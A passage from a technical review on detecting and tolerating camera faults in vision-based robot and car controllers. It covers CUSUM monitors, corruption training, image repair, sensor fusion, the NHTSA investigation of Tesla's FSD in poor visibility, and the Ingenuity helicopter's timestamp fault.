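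*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), a study of a small racing robot, uses a stricter design. The researchers tuned their monitor on eight kinds of image damage, including fog and frost, and tested it on two others, darkness and blur.

A monitor that raises no false alarms in testing could still raise many on the road. AD² raised none on 1,780 normal samples, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/1,780, or 0.17 per cent, by the standard rule for zero observed failures, which Gao and colleagues explain in their survey. At 20 checks a second, that would be about two false alarms a minute.

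### Images, movement and actions together

A robot arm has an advantage over a car, because its joint sensors measure exactly where the gripper is. ActFovea, the monitor by Yu and colleagues, checks whether the images, the joint measurements and the commanded actions agree. It calculates where the gripper should appear in each camera image and how it should move, then looks for it there. It also checks the age of the images, looks for signs of repetition, and estimates how far the picture lags behind the arm. A nearly motionless image could come from a frozen camera or a paused arm, but if the joints are moving, the camera must have frozen.

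ActFovea infers the kind of disturbance from the pattern of disagreement and chooses a response. If the images are late, it shifts them to match the arm's current position. If something covers part of the view, it tries to restore the hidden part using earlier clean images. If the image is frozen, there is nothing to restore, so ActFovea stops the arm.

Yu and colleagues tested this with π0 on 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 attempts per condition. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed its task:

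| Condition | No monitor | Timestamp rule | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 0% | 86.0% |
| Pattern over part of the view | 49.3% | 48.5% | 90.3% |
| Frozen images | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |

The zero in the last row is intended, because ActFovea stopped the robot safely in all 2,000 attempts with frozen images. After ActFovea detected the freeze, the arm carried out two more small actions on average, compared with 259 with the stopping procedure switched off. The success rate with normal images did not fall, so false alarms rarely spoiled a task.

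The timestamp rule also held the arm still most of the time that the images were frozen, but Yu and colleagues counted these attempts as unprotected because the rule never formally ended them. The gap between the two methods is therefore smaller than the headline result suggests.

ActFovea was tested only in simulation, and only on disturbances for which it has a prepared response. Its repair for a partly covered view needs clean images from before the disturbance, so it would not help a robot that starts work with a dirty lens. For frozen images, the published step counts start when the fault is detected, not when it begins. The violent movements that Suh and colleagues observed with a frozen wrist camera took time to develop, so a monitor that responds within a second would probably prevent most of them.

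### The price of fewer false alarms

Every monitor with an alarm threshold trades false alarms against delay. Suppose a residual r normally averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises its average by δ. If the monitor judges each frame separately, small shifts disappear in the noise. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, instead adds up the evidence over many frames:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + δ(rₖ − δ/2))

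While the camera is healthy, the new term is negative on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the fault begins, the sum grows by δ²/2 per frame on average. The alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold of about ln N, where N is the desired average number of frames between false alarms. The mean delay in frames is therefore about

ln N / (δ²/2)

No other method can detect the fault much sooner. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the field, this is the lower limit on the mean delay when false alarms are rare. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM approaches the smallest possible worst-case delay, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024). The quantity δ²/2 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the section on undetectable errors, calculated for this example. A fault that leaves the residual unchanged has a divergence of zero, so the delay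 is infinite.

At 30 frames a second, one false alarm an hour means N = 108,000, and ln N is about 11.6. These are the resulting mean delays:

| Shift caused by the fault | One false alarm a minute | One an hour | One in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 2.0 s | 3.1 s | 4.9 s |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 1.2 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.12 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |

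The size of the shift affects the detection delay much more than the false-alarm rate does. Doubling the shift cuts the delay to a quarter, while making false alarms a thousand times rarer lengthens it by only 60 per cent. It is therefore better to look for a better signal before relaxing the threshold. Adding up evidence across frames also greatly shortens the delay. With one false alarm an hour, a monitor that judged each frame separately would take about seven minutes on average to detect a shift of 0.5, compared with 3.1 seconds for CUSUM.

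These delays are optimistic for cameras because the formula assumes that the noise in each frame is independent. Successive video frames show almost the same scene, so an odd shadow can raise the residual for many frames in a row. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the formula can still hold for dependent data if the average evidence per frame settles to a constant, but that constant may be small. If the noise in consecutive frames has a correlation of 0.9, each new frame adds only about a nineteenth as much evidence of a lasting shift as an independent frame would, and the 3.1-second delay grows to about a minute.

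The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the alarm does. If each alarm stops the car, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would make 10,000 unnecessary stops a day at one false alarm per car per hour, and ten at one per 1,000 hours. If the alarm alerts a human driver, the share of alarms that are genuine also matters. If a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and a false alarm once an hour, a driver sees about 1,000 false alarms for each real one and may stop responding. To measure this share, engineers need a record of faults that is separate from the alarms. Gao and colleagues point out that an alarm isn't false just because no accident followed, since the response to the alarm may have prevented one.

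The formula gives the shift needed to detect a frozen image in the lane-keeping loop within the time budget. The loop runs at 20 frames a second, so one false alarm an hour is one in 72,000 frames. If the driver has to react and 0.6 seconds remain for detection, the freeze must shift the residual by about 1.4 standard deviations. If a backup controller takes over and the monitor has two seconds, a shift of 0.75 standard deviations is enough. Both figures are for the average delay, so some detections will take longer. Staying within the limit nearly every time requires a larger shift or a faster reaction.

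## Does a fault-tolerant controller hide the fault?

Engineers also build controllers that keep working with a faulty camera, because a machine that stopped for every muddy lens would be useless in bad weather. They can train the model on damaged images, repair each image before the model receives it, replace the features computed from the faulty camera's images, smooth the readings over time, or rely on other sensors. All of these methods can hide signs that would otherwise alert a monitor or a person to the fault.

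Control engineers call this fault hiding. *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018), a study of small generators on a power grid, places a correcting block between the controller and the faulty machine, so that the controller can carry on unchanged. For a faulty sensor, the block is a virtual sensor. In slightly simplified form, the formula in *Fault Tolerant Control of Power Systems in presence of Sensor Failure* (2015) is

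ỹ = P y + (C − P C) x̂

The matrix P lets healthy readings through and blocks faulty ones. The controller receives Cx̂ in place of a blocked reading, which is the value a model of the machine predicts from the remaining sensors. This works only if those sensors still make the state observable.

The residual of the replaced reading, ỹ − Cx̂, is exactly zero, so a monitor after the block would find no error. The fault is known only because the system had to detect it before switching the sensor off. *Fault-tolerant control under controller-driven sampling using virtual actuator strategy* (2013) states that hiding an actuator fault likewise works once the system has diagnosed the fault correctly. The controller in *Fault tolerant controller design for a class of affine nonlinear systems* (2020) instead adapts to actuator faults without separate units for detecting and identifying them. That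 saves components but removes the units that would have reported the fault.

### Training on damaged images

Corruption training needs no fault detection either. Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in 20 per cent of the training samples. The table shows success rates on simulated tasks, with proprioception and with faults from the start:

| Training | No fault | Scene camera black | Scene camera frozen | Wrist camera black | Wrist camera frozen |
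|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged images only | 93% | 22% | 3% | 21% | 0% |
| Scene camera black in 20% of samples | 95% | 94% | 53% | 14% | 0% |
| Wrist camera black in 20% of samples | 93% | 17% | 0% | 73% | 30% |
| Either camera black, 10% each | 94% | 86% | 13% | 68% | 9% |

The success rate with a frozen scene camera rose from 2.7 to 53.0 per cent, the average of two training runs that reached 45 and 61 per cent. The training contained no frozen images. The protection did not carry over from one camera to the other.

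The retrained model's attention shifted towards the working camera, but forcing a similar shift in the original model raised success with a black scene camera only from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent. Transplanting the retrained vision encoder, which turns images into features, into the original model raised success from 23 to 38 per cent, while transplanting the large vision-language network behind it raised success to 90 per cent. Retraining therefore seems to have mainly changed how the model combines its inputs, rather than improved how it processes black images.

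After scene-camera training, the robot succeeded in 94.0 per cent of attempts when the scene camera's image was black and 94.7 per cent when the camera worked. Its contact with other objects was also about normal. An operator who judged the robot only by its performance would therefore have no reason to suspect a dead camera, although checking the raw image would reveal it immediately.

Training reduced some kinds of harm but not all. When the scene camera froze, training cut the share of attempts in which the robot moved other objects from 25 to 6 per cent. When the wrist camera froze, wrist-camera training made excessive joint speeds rarer in models without proprioception, but contact with other objects rose from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent of the time.

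### Repairing the image

Another approach repairs the controller's input and leaves the controller unchanged. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair network called ACO-MoE. In its robot version, a router picks one of seven repair networks, called experts, based on each image. The chosen expert calculates a correction for every pixel and adds it to the image.

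The researchers trained ACO-MoE on images from robot demonstrations to which they had added rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, darkness or compression damage. The network learned to reproduce the undamaged originals. They then placed it in front of an unchanged π0.5 model on a real Piper arm, which had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster:

| Condition | Successes without repair | Successes with repair |
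|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Artificial motion blur | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Dimmed room with artificial noise | 0 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

Repairing both camera images took 1.3 milliseconds, about 1 per cent of the time π0.5 needs to plan its movements.

The gain is too large to be chance, but it covers kinds of damage that the network was trained on. In a separate set of simulated control tasks, the average score was 769 with clean images. ACO-MoE kept the score between 738 and 744 with four unfamiliar kinds of damage, including frost and shadows, but the score fell to 536 with defocus and 646 with part of the view covered. Fang and colleagues leave real lens contamination to future work.

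Without repair, the robot's behaviour made the trouble obvious. Under motion blur, the gripper opened and closed 4 to 13 times per run as the arm repeatedly tried to grasp the object. In the dark room, the arm hardly approached the objects. With repair, these signs mostly disappeared, although the camera images were as bad as before.

### What the repair network makes up

Blur and darkness destroy information, so different scenes can produce the same damaged image. For example, averaging two neighbouring pixels gives a brightness of 150 whether they started at 100 and 200 or both at 150. A repair network has to choose between such possibilities, and its training determines how it chooses.

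ACO-MoE's training mainly minimised the absolute difference between repaired and original pixels. The best output under this measure is the median of each pixel's possible values. Suppose that, among training images with a certain smear, the smear covered an empty table in 60 per cent and a dark cup in the other 40 per cent. The best output is then an empty table, and nothing in the repaired image marks it as a guess.

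A repaired image can be good enough for a task without being accurate. Under stronger blur, a version of ACO-MoE trained to favour the gripper and the task objects succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the cup, compared with none of 10 without repair. In the logged images from the fixed camera, repair reduced the typical error around the gripper and objects from about 45 to 26 brightness levels out of 255. The remaining error evidently mattered little for this task, but it could matter for one that depends on finer detail.

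*HalluGen* (2025) says that invented details in restored images are still hard to detect or measure. *Robust-U1* (2026) measured their effect on a model that answers questions about images. The model gave the same answer from the restored image as from the clean original in 92.3 per cent of cases. The restored image led to a worse answer in 4.1 per cent of cases and a better one in 0.8 per cent.

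These percentages do not directly give a robot's failure rate. A robot may correct a wrong detail that appears in only one frame. But if the damage and the view stay nearly the same, the repair network will probably make the same mistake frame after frame. In the lane-keeping example, a constant error moved the car much further off course than a randomly varying error of the same size.

### Replacing the faulty camera's features

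Suh and colleagues also tried a method that needs no retraining and does not reconstruct the image. They calculated the average features of each camera over clean images and gave these to the model whenever that camera failed. The system made the replacement if every pixel was black or if an image exactly repeated the previous one. The table shows π0.5's successes in 150 simulated attempts per condition:

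| Fault | Original features | Average features |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black from the start | 34 (23%) | 97 (65%) |
| Scene camera frozen from the start | 9 (6%) | 102 (68%) |
| Wrist camera black from the start | 35 (23%) | 36 (24%) |
| Wrist camera frozen from the start | 0 (0%) | 39 (26%) |
| Wrist camera black from the grasp | 115 (77%) | 76 (51%) |
| Wrist camera frozen from the grasp | 103 (69%) | 71 (47%) |

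Replacement helped most when the scene camera froze, because it removed an outdated view that the model would otherwise have followed. It made matters worse when the wrist camera failed during the grasp. At that point the frozen image was still roughly correct, so replacing it may have removed useful information.

For the black scene camera, success rose from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent, but the share of attempts in which the robot moved another object also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image limits the damage the robot can do by making it move less. By contrast, the model may act on the average features as if they were a real view, although they contain no information about the current scene. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

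The replacement would also hide the fault from a feature-distance test. The replaced features are the average of the features from normal images, so their distance from that average is zero, and the missing view would get the most normal score possible.

### Smoothing and the price of accuracy

Smoothing limits the effect of a bad reading by combining it with a prediction from earlier readings. Consider again the camera that watches a self-closing door, whose opening angle shrinks by 10 per cent per step. A simple filter updates its estimate x̂ with each new reading y:

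x̂ₖ₊₁ = 0.9x̂ₖ + K(yₖ₊₁ − 0.9x̂ₖ)

With a gain K of 1, the filter believes the camera completely, and with a gain of 0 it ignores the camera. If random pushes on the door have a variance of q and the camera's noise has a variance of r, the variance of the filter's error is

((1 − K)²q + K²r) / (1 − 0.81(1 − K)²)

The Kalman filter, the standard choice in control engineering, uses the gain that minimises this error for the expected noise. If both the pushes and the noise have a standard deviation of one degree, that gain is about 0.6. The table shows the filter's typical error if the camera becomes noisier than expected:

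| Filter | Camera noise 1° | Camera noise 2° | Camera noise 3° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter tuned for 1° (K = 0.6) | 0.77° | 1.35° | 1.97° |
| More cautious filter (K = 0.3) | 0.98° | 1.19° | 1.47° |
| Filter that ignores the camera (K = 0) | 2.29° | 2.29° | 2.29° |
| Kalman filter retuned for the actual noise | 0.77° | 1.18° | 1.43° |

*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable for linear filters with a fixed gain. The paper defines sensitivity as the rate at which the error variance grows with the variance of the camera noise. In the door example, sensitivity is the factor that multiplies r in the formula, about 0.41 for the Kalman filter and 0.15 for the cautious one. For each permitted level of error under the expected noise, the paper finds the filter with the lowest sensitivity.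 This minimum always rises as the permitted error shrinks.

The proof assumes bell-curve noise that is independent from one moment to the next. To test whether the trade-off persists without bell-curve noise, Al Makdah and colleagues took perception errors from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather and tested six filters. The filter that was most accurate in clear weather lost the largest share of its accuracy in rain. The proof applies to noisier readings, but not to a frozen image or a constant bias. It also does not imply that every robust method reduces accuracy, since corruption training did not lower π0.5's success with normal images.

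The last row of the table shows a way to avoid the trade-off. A filter that adjusts its gain when the noise changes doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy in normal conditions. To adjust it, the system must detect the fault, or at least its effect on the noise.

Smoothing can also hide a lasting error. If the door camera permanently reads b degrees too high, the Kalman filter's estimate ends up 0.94b too high, which leaves a residual of only 0.16b. The cautious filter leaves a residual of 0.27b. For the car in its lane, the estimate eventually ends up off by the whole bias with either gain, so the residual falls to zero.

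### Sensor fusion and latent faults

Combining sensors can hide a fault even when the sensors clearly disagree. Suppose a car estimates its position by giving the camera a weight of 10 per cent and the lidar 90 per cent. If the camera is wrong by 30 centimetres and the lidar is correct, the combined position is off by only 3 centimetres. The disagreement can be measured before the readings are combined, but later components cannot recover it if they receive only the combined position.

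In the Apollo tests by Tian and colleagues, a misaligned camera did almost no harm, for a similar reason. The researchers also suggest that a fusion system can compensate for a slowly ageing lidar by relying more on other sensors, until the ageing reaches a critical level. But weak or missing laser beams still caused about 61 violations per 100 scenarios, compared with 79 to 95 for most other lidar faults.

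A fault is latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the user does not notice it either. It may do no harm by itself, but it uses up the reserve that the machine needs for the next fault. Suppose a robot can work with either of two cameras, and each fails independently about once in 1,000 hours. The time until both are out of action depends mainly on how soon someone learns of the first failure:

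| What happens after the first camera fails | Average time until both are out |
|---|---|
| The robot reports it and someone repairs it within an hour | About 500,000 hours |
| Nobody notices, but a technician checks the cameras every 100 hours | About 11,000 hours |
| Nobody notices or checks | 1,500 hours |

The second camera adds little safety if the first can fail unnoticed. Corruption training can cause this, because an operator has no reason to repair a dead scene camera while the robot still works normally. The model was also not trained for the second failure, because Suh and colleagues never blacked out both cameras at once.

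A backup sensor must also be able to do the job of the sensor it backs up. Apollo's lidar could compensate for a misaligned camera, but its camera did little to compensate for a misaligned lidar. When Tian and colleagues misaligned only the lidar, Apollo committed violations in 91 to 95 of 100 scenarios, compared with 96 when they misaligned the camera too.

### Checking the image before repairing it

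A fault-tolerant controller can still report faults if the system checks the raw image and records any fault before repairing or replacing the image. The order matters because the Kullback-Leibler divergence between normal and faulty data limits the best possible detector, and no processing can increase this divergence. A monitor placed after the repair can therefore at best match one placed before it. If the repair were perfect, the divergence after it would be zero and no monitor there could do better than chance.

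The strongest evidence that the two can coexist comes from ActFovea, the safeguard for robot arms by Yu and colleagues, which runs its checks on the raw images before it attempts a repair. When a semi-transparent pattern covers part of the view, each affected pixel is a mixture of the scene X and the pattern Q:

P = (1 − α)X + αQ, so X = (P − αQ) / (1 − α)

ActFovea estimates α and Q by comparing the first affected image with an earlier clean one. If α is 0.5, dividing by 1 − α doubles any error in P. At 0.9, it multiplies the error by ten. At 1, the pattern is opaque and none of the scene can be recovered.

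ActFovea therefore keeps the raw image as a fallback. It rejects a repair if the quality is too low in any affected camera. Otherwise, it has the robot's model plan movements separately from the raw and repaired images. If the first three movements agree, it uses the plan from the raw image. If they differ, it uses the repaired image only when the evidence for the repair is strong. In the simulated tests described in the previous section, this let the robot tolerate a partly covered view and still refuse to continue with frozen images.

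The other methods could also report the fault. Suh and colleagues' feature replacement starts by checking the raw image, and that check could send an alert at the same time. But the check is too simple for many real faults, because a camera with a covered lens produces some noise rather than perfect black.

ACO-MoE produces a fault signal as a by-product. Its router received no labels for the kind of damage in each image, yet in the robot trials with artificial damage it chose the same expert for the same condition in 11,687 of 11,688 decisions. One expert handled clean images, another blur, another darkness and another noise. In the dimmed room, the router chose the darkness expert all 5,828 times. An engineer could log these choices and set an alert for when the router stops choosing the expert for clean images. But the router must choose one of its seven experts for every image, so its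 choice for a cracked lens might be misleading.

Fault tolerance can make detection easier, because it gives the monitor more time. A monitor with very few false alarms can need several seconds to detect a small shift in its residual, which is too long for the car with the frozen camera in the lane-keeping example. If the controller can drive safely for a minute despite the fault, the same monitor has enough time, and the car can finish a manoeuvre before it pulls over.

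## What have crashes and other failures in service shown?

A US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) provides unusually direct evidence from public roads. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. The investigators want to know whether it detects when its camera images become unreliable and warns the driver in time.

### The investigation of Tesla

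The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), FSD was on in all four. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. The agency estimated that 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

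On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the case covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

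In 2024, NHTSA described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, and in 2026 it described the defect more specifically as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla has had a monitor for this purpose, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, since it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this monitor missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the controller and its monitor failed together. If both rely on the same images, glare could be a common-cause fault that disables both. NHTSA has asked Tesla how the monitor works, but no public answer exists. The agency has not ruled that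 the vehicles are defective, and its findings so far are reasons to investigate further.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to NHTSA's closing document for the first stage, Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not that it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover both versions of the monitor.

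All the conditions that NHTSA names lie outside the camera, so the case is poor evidence about cracked lenses, frozen images or misaligned cameras. NHTSA's definition also excludes conditions that a car can deal with itself, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights.

### The driver as the last check

A supervising driver acts as a second sensor, but not a fully independent one. Fog and dust affect the driver's view too, and low sun can dazzle the driver and the forward cameras at the same time. A driver who is watching the road can tell that visibility is poor, but needs an alert to know how much worse it is for the cameras.

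NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla, says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency asked Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asked Tesla to check 15 public statements against what the system can do. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post saying it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

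On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Because these cars have no driver to warn, an alert is useful only if it makes the car slow down, stop or call for remote help. NHTSA's audit concerns the Cybercab's certification under federal safety standards, and the agency has not linked the audit to camera errors.

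### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

The July letter contains 24 requests. One of them divides the monitor's response into intervals and asks Tesla for the length of each, for every kind and severity of poor visibility:

- from the moment an obscured area first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay on or switch off
- from the first detection until the driver receives an alert
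- from the alert until the system switches off.

These intervals and the driver's reaction time determine whether a warning fits the time budget described in the section on monitors. The intervals also help locate a delay. If recognition takes three seconds, the monitor needs a better signal, but a long wait between recognition and alert may come from a deliberately cautious threshold.

The same request includes a question about which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla can use tests to answer this for conditions that its engineers have thought of. For other conditions, it would need recordings of poor images that the monitor did not flag.

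NHTSA also wants the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the monitor, which it calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks whether changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real cases. For each crash, it asks how long before the impact the last visibility alert came, and whether the system had produced any alerts that the driver never saw. Such a hidden alert would mean that the car had detected the fault without warning the driver.

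Tesla's answers were originally due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on crash data and the "Radar Saves Us" document discussed below. The answer to the request about the intervals was still due in August. In early December 2026, the analysis still appeared to be open, with no published answers from Tesla and no recall.

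### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar?

Tesla dropped radar because Musk considered cameras safer without it. In messages to Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, he argued that vision had become so good that radar worsened the signal-to-noise ratio. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but wrote that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek, which openly criticizes Tesla on this point, replies that high-resolution radar has been available for years.

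Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now chief product officer at General Motors, made the opposite case in an October 2026 interview with The Verge. Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*, a Romanian report on the interview, gives two physical advantages of radar: it measures an object's relative speed directly, and it can keep working in dense fog, glare or dust. But radar has poorer resolution and trouble identifying objects, so its advocates want to use it alongside cameras. General Motors plans to combine cameras, radar and lidar in a system for 2028, so Anderson has a commercial interest in the argument, as Musk does in cameras.

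A small calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre in clear weather and 10 metres in glare, while a radar has a typical error of 3 metres in either condition. The errors are independent, and the system takes a weighted average of the two readings.

| Method | Typical error, clear weather | Typical error, glare |
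|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 m | 10 m |
| Radar alone | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Average with equal weights | 1.6 m | 5.2 m |
| Weights chosen for clear weather (camera 90%, radar 10%) | 0.95 m | 9.0 m |
| Weights adjusted to the conditions | 0.95 m | 2.9 m |

In clear weather, radar makes the estimate worse if it is badly weighted, as Musk argues, and improves it by only 5 per cent if it is well weighted. In glare, radar can remove most of the error, but only if the system has detected that the camera is unreliable. With weights chosen for clear weather, radar hardly helps in glare.

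The radar makes that detection easier, however, because a monitor can compare its readings with the camera's, which isn't possible in a camera-only car. The two readings typically differ by 3.2 metres in clear weather and 10.4 metres in glare, so the monitor could treat a growing difference as a warning.

The calculation leaves out the hardest part of the engineering, which is deciding what a car should do when two sensors disagree about whether something is there. A radar may report a metal sign or a bridge as an obstacle, so the car must either brake for some false detections or ignore some real obstacles. The nine crashes don't settle the dispute either, because NHTSA has published no analysis of whether radar would have detected the vehicles and the pedestrian that FSD hit.

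Tesla may have studied the question. During the first stage of the investigation, it gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and it has requested related messages, test records and reports. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the document is not public.

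### Tesla's photon-counting claim

Tesla has also proposed a remedy for glare that keeps the cameras. According to NHTSA, Tesla announced "direct photon counting" in an April 2025 earnings call and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The agency has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it. It also asked whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash.

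If the term means that the network receives the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed picture, the idea is partly sound, because image processing compresses the range of brightness and can discard faint differences that the sensor recorded. But raw counts still contain photon noise. Suppose a pixel would collect 1,000 photons from the road or 1,100 from a car. The count varies by about 32 by chance, so the difference of 100 stands out. If glare adds 100,000 photons to both counts, the variation rises to about 320, and the difference is about a third of the noise.

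A network can recover some of this by combining pixels. Averaging over 100 pixels makes the difference about three times the noise again, so the technique should help more with a nearby car than with a distant one that covers few pixels. It cannot recover anything from cells that have reached their maximum. In dense fog or dust, too little of the object's light reaches the camera for raw counts to make much difference. Tesla therefore overstates what this mechanism could do when it says "eliminates", at least in strong glare.

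### Ingenuity's sixth flight

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity's swinging flight in May 2021, mentioned in the opening section, has been documented publicly in far more detail than any of the Tesla crashes. Engineers wrote the helicopter's navigation software by hand, but the case still matters for learned controllers because the fault was in the path that delivers the images, and every camera-based controller has such a path.

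Between pictures, the software calculated the helicopter's position, speed and tilt from an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Small errors in these measurements add up quickly, so the software used each new picture to correct its estimate. To do this, it had to know exactly when the camera had taken the picture.

After the lost frame, the pictures had the wrong timestamps. If the timestamps were off by one frame, or a thirtieth of a second, while the helicopter was tilting at 30 degrees a second, the picture would be one degree away from what the software predicted. From a height of ten metres, that is a mismatch of 17 centimetres on the ground. Each false correction moved the helicopter, which changed the next mismatch. Because the error depended on the helicopter's own motion, it could not average out like random noise.

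Nobody could have taken over, because radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. The helicopter survived partly because its software stopped using the camera's pictures just before landing, and the swinging stopped. The engineers had designed the software to do this to keep the motion estimates smooth at touchdown, not to handle wrong timestamps. This safeguard worked without detecting the fault, much like the joint limits on the WidowX robot arm.

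### Missing details in the crash reports

Most crash reports contain much less detail than NASA's account. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the Tesla case were either fully redacted or requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's responses is entirely confidential. In April 2026, a federal judge held that Tesla's crash descriptions and its hardware and software version data qualify as confidential because disclosure would harm the company competitively, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

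Without those details, an outsider often can't tell whether a camera error was involved. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla had stopped on a motorway before another vehicle hit it. Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance was on but withheld the description and the software version. The car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the driver may have fallen ill or asleep.

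Robotaxi records have the same gap. Tesla's fleet in Austin had at least 14 incidents between June 2025 and February 2026, and the company redacted the description of every one (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA's reporting order covers only road vehicles, so it provides no comparable list for drones or factory robots.

Even when a crash is described in more detail, its cause can remain unclear. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played a part, although flares and flashing lights can interfere with a camera.

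### Counts without rates

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles does not give a crash rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in glare, fog or dust. The 3.2 million includes every US Tesla that has ever had FSD switched on, even briefly. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage by visibility, so even a complete answer would not give the risk per kilometre in glare or show whether human drivers do better in the same conditions.

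Monthly totals have a similar weakness. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts a record 236 crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. But the number of paying FSD customers also rose from 1.04 million to 1.74 million in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). Two thirds more customers will probably have more crashes, even if the system is no more dangerous than before. The total also includes crashes with Autopilot, Tesla's older system, and crashes in perfect visibility.

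The counts are probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that some went unreported as a result. Asianet Newsable reported that in a separate investigation of traffic violations, keyword searches returned so many unrelated items that Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. The counts also depend on how an FSD crash is defined. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) included a crash if FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The 2026 letter reduced this to 15 seconds, which excludes a crash 20 seconds after the driver takes over.

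### Silent faults

Camera faults that never lead to a crash almost never appear in these records. If a tilted camera makes a car drive 30 centimetres off centre for months, there is no crash to report, and the owner may not notice anything worth reporting. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints behind the Tesla case. All nine crashes came to light through Tesla, mandatory crash reports or the media.

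Crash reports are also a biased sample for judging a monitor, because a successful warning usually prevents the crash that would have been reported. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 episodes of blinding glare and its monitor warns in time in 9,000 of them. If 10 of the 1,000 missed episodes and one of the other 9,000 end in crashes, the monitor will have failed in 10 of the 11 crashes. Someone who reads only the crash reports would see a failure rate of 91 per cent, although the monitor missed only 10 per cent of the episodes. The other 990 missed episodes would not appear in any public record.

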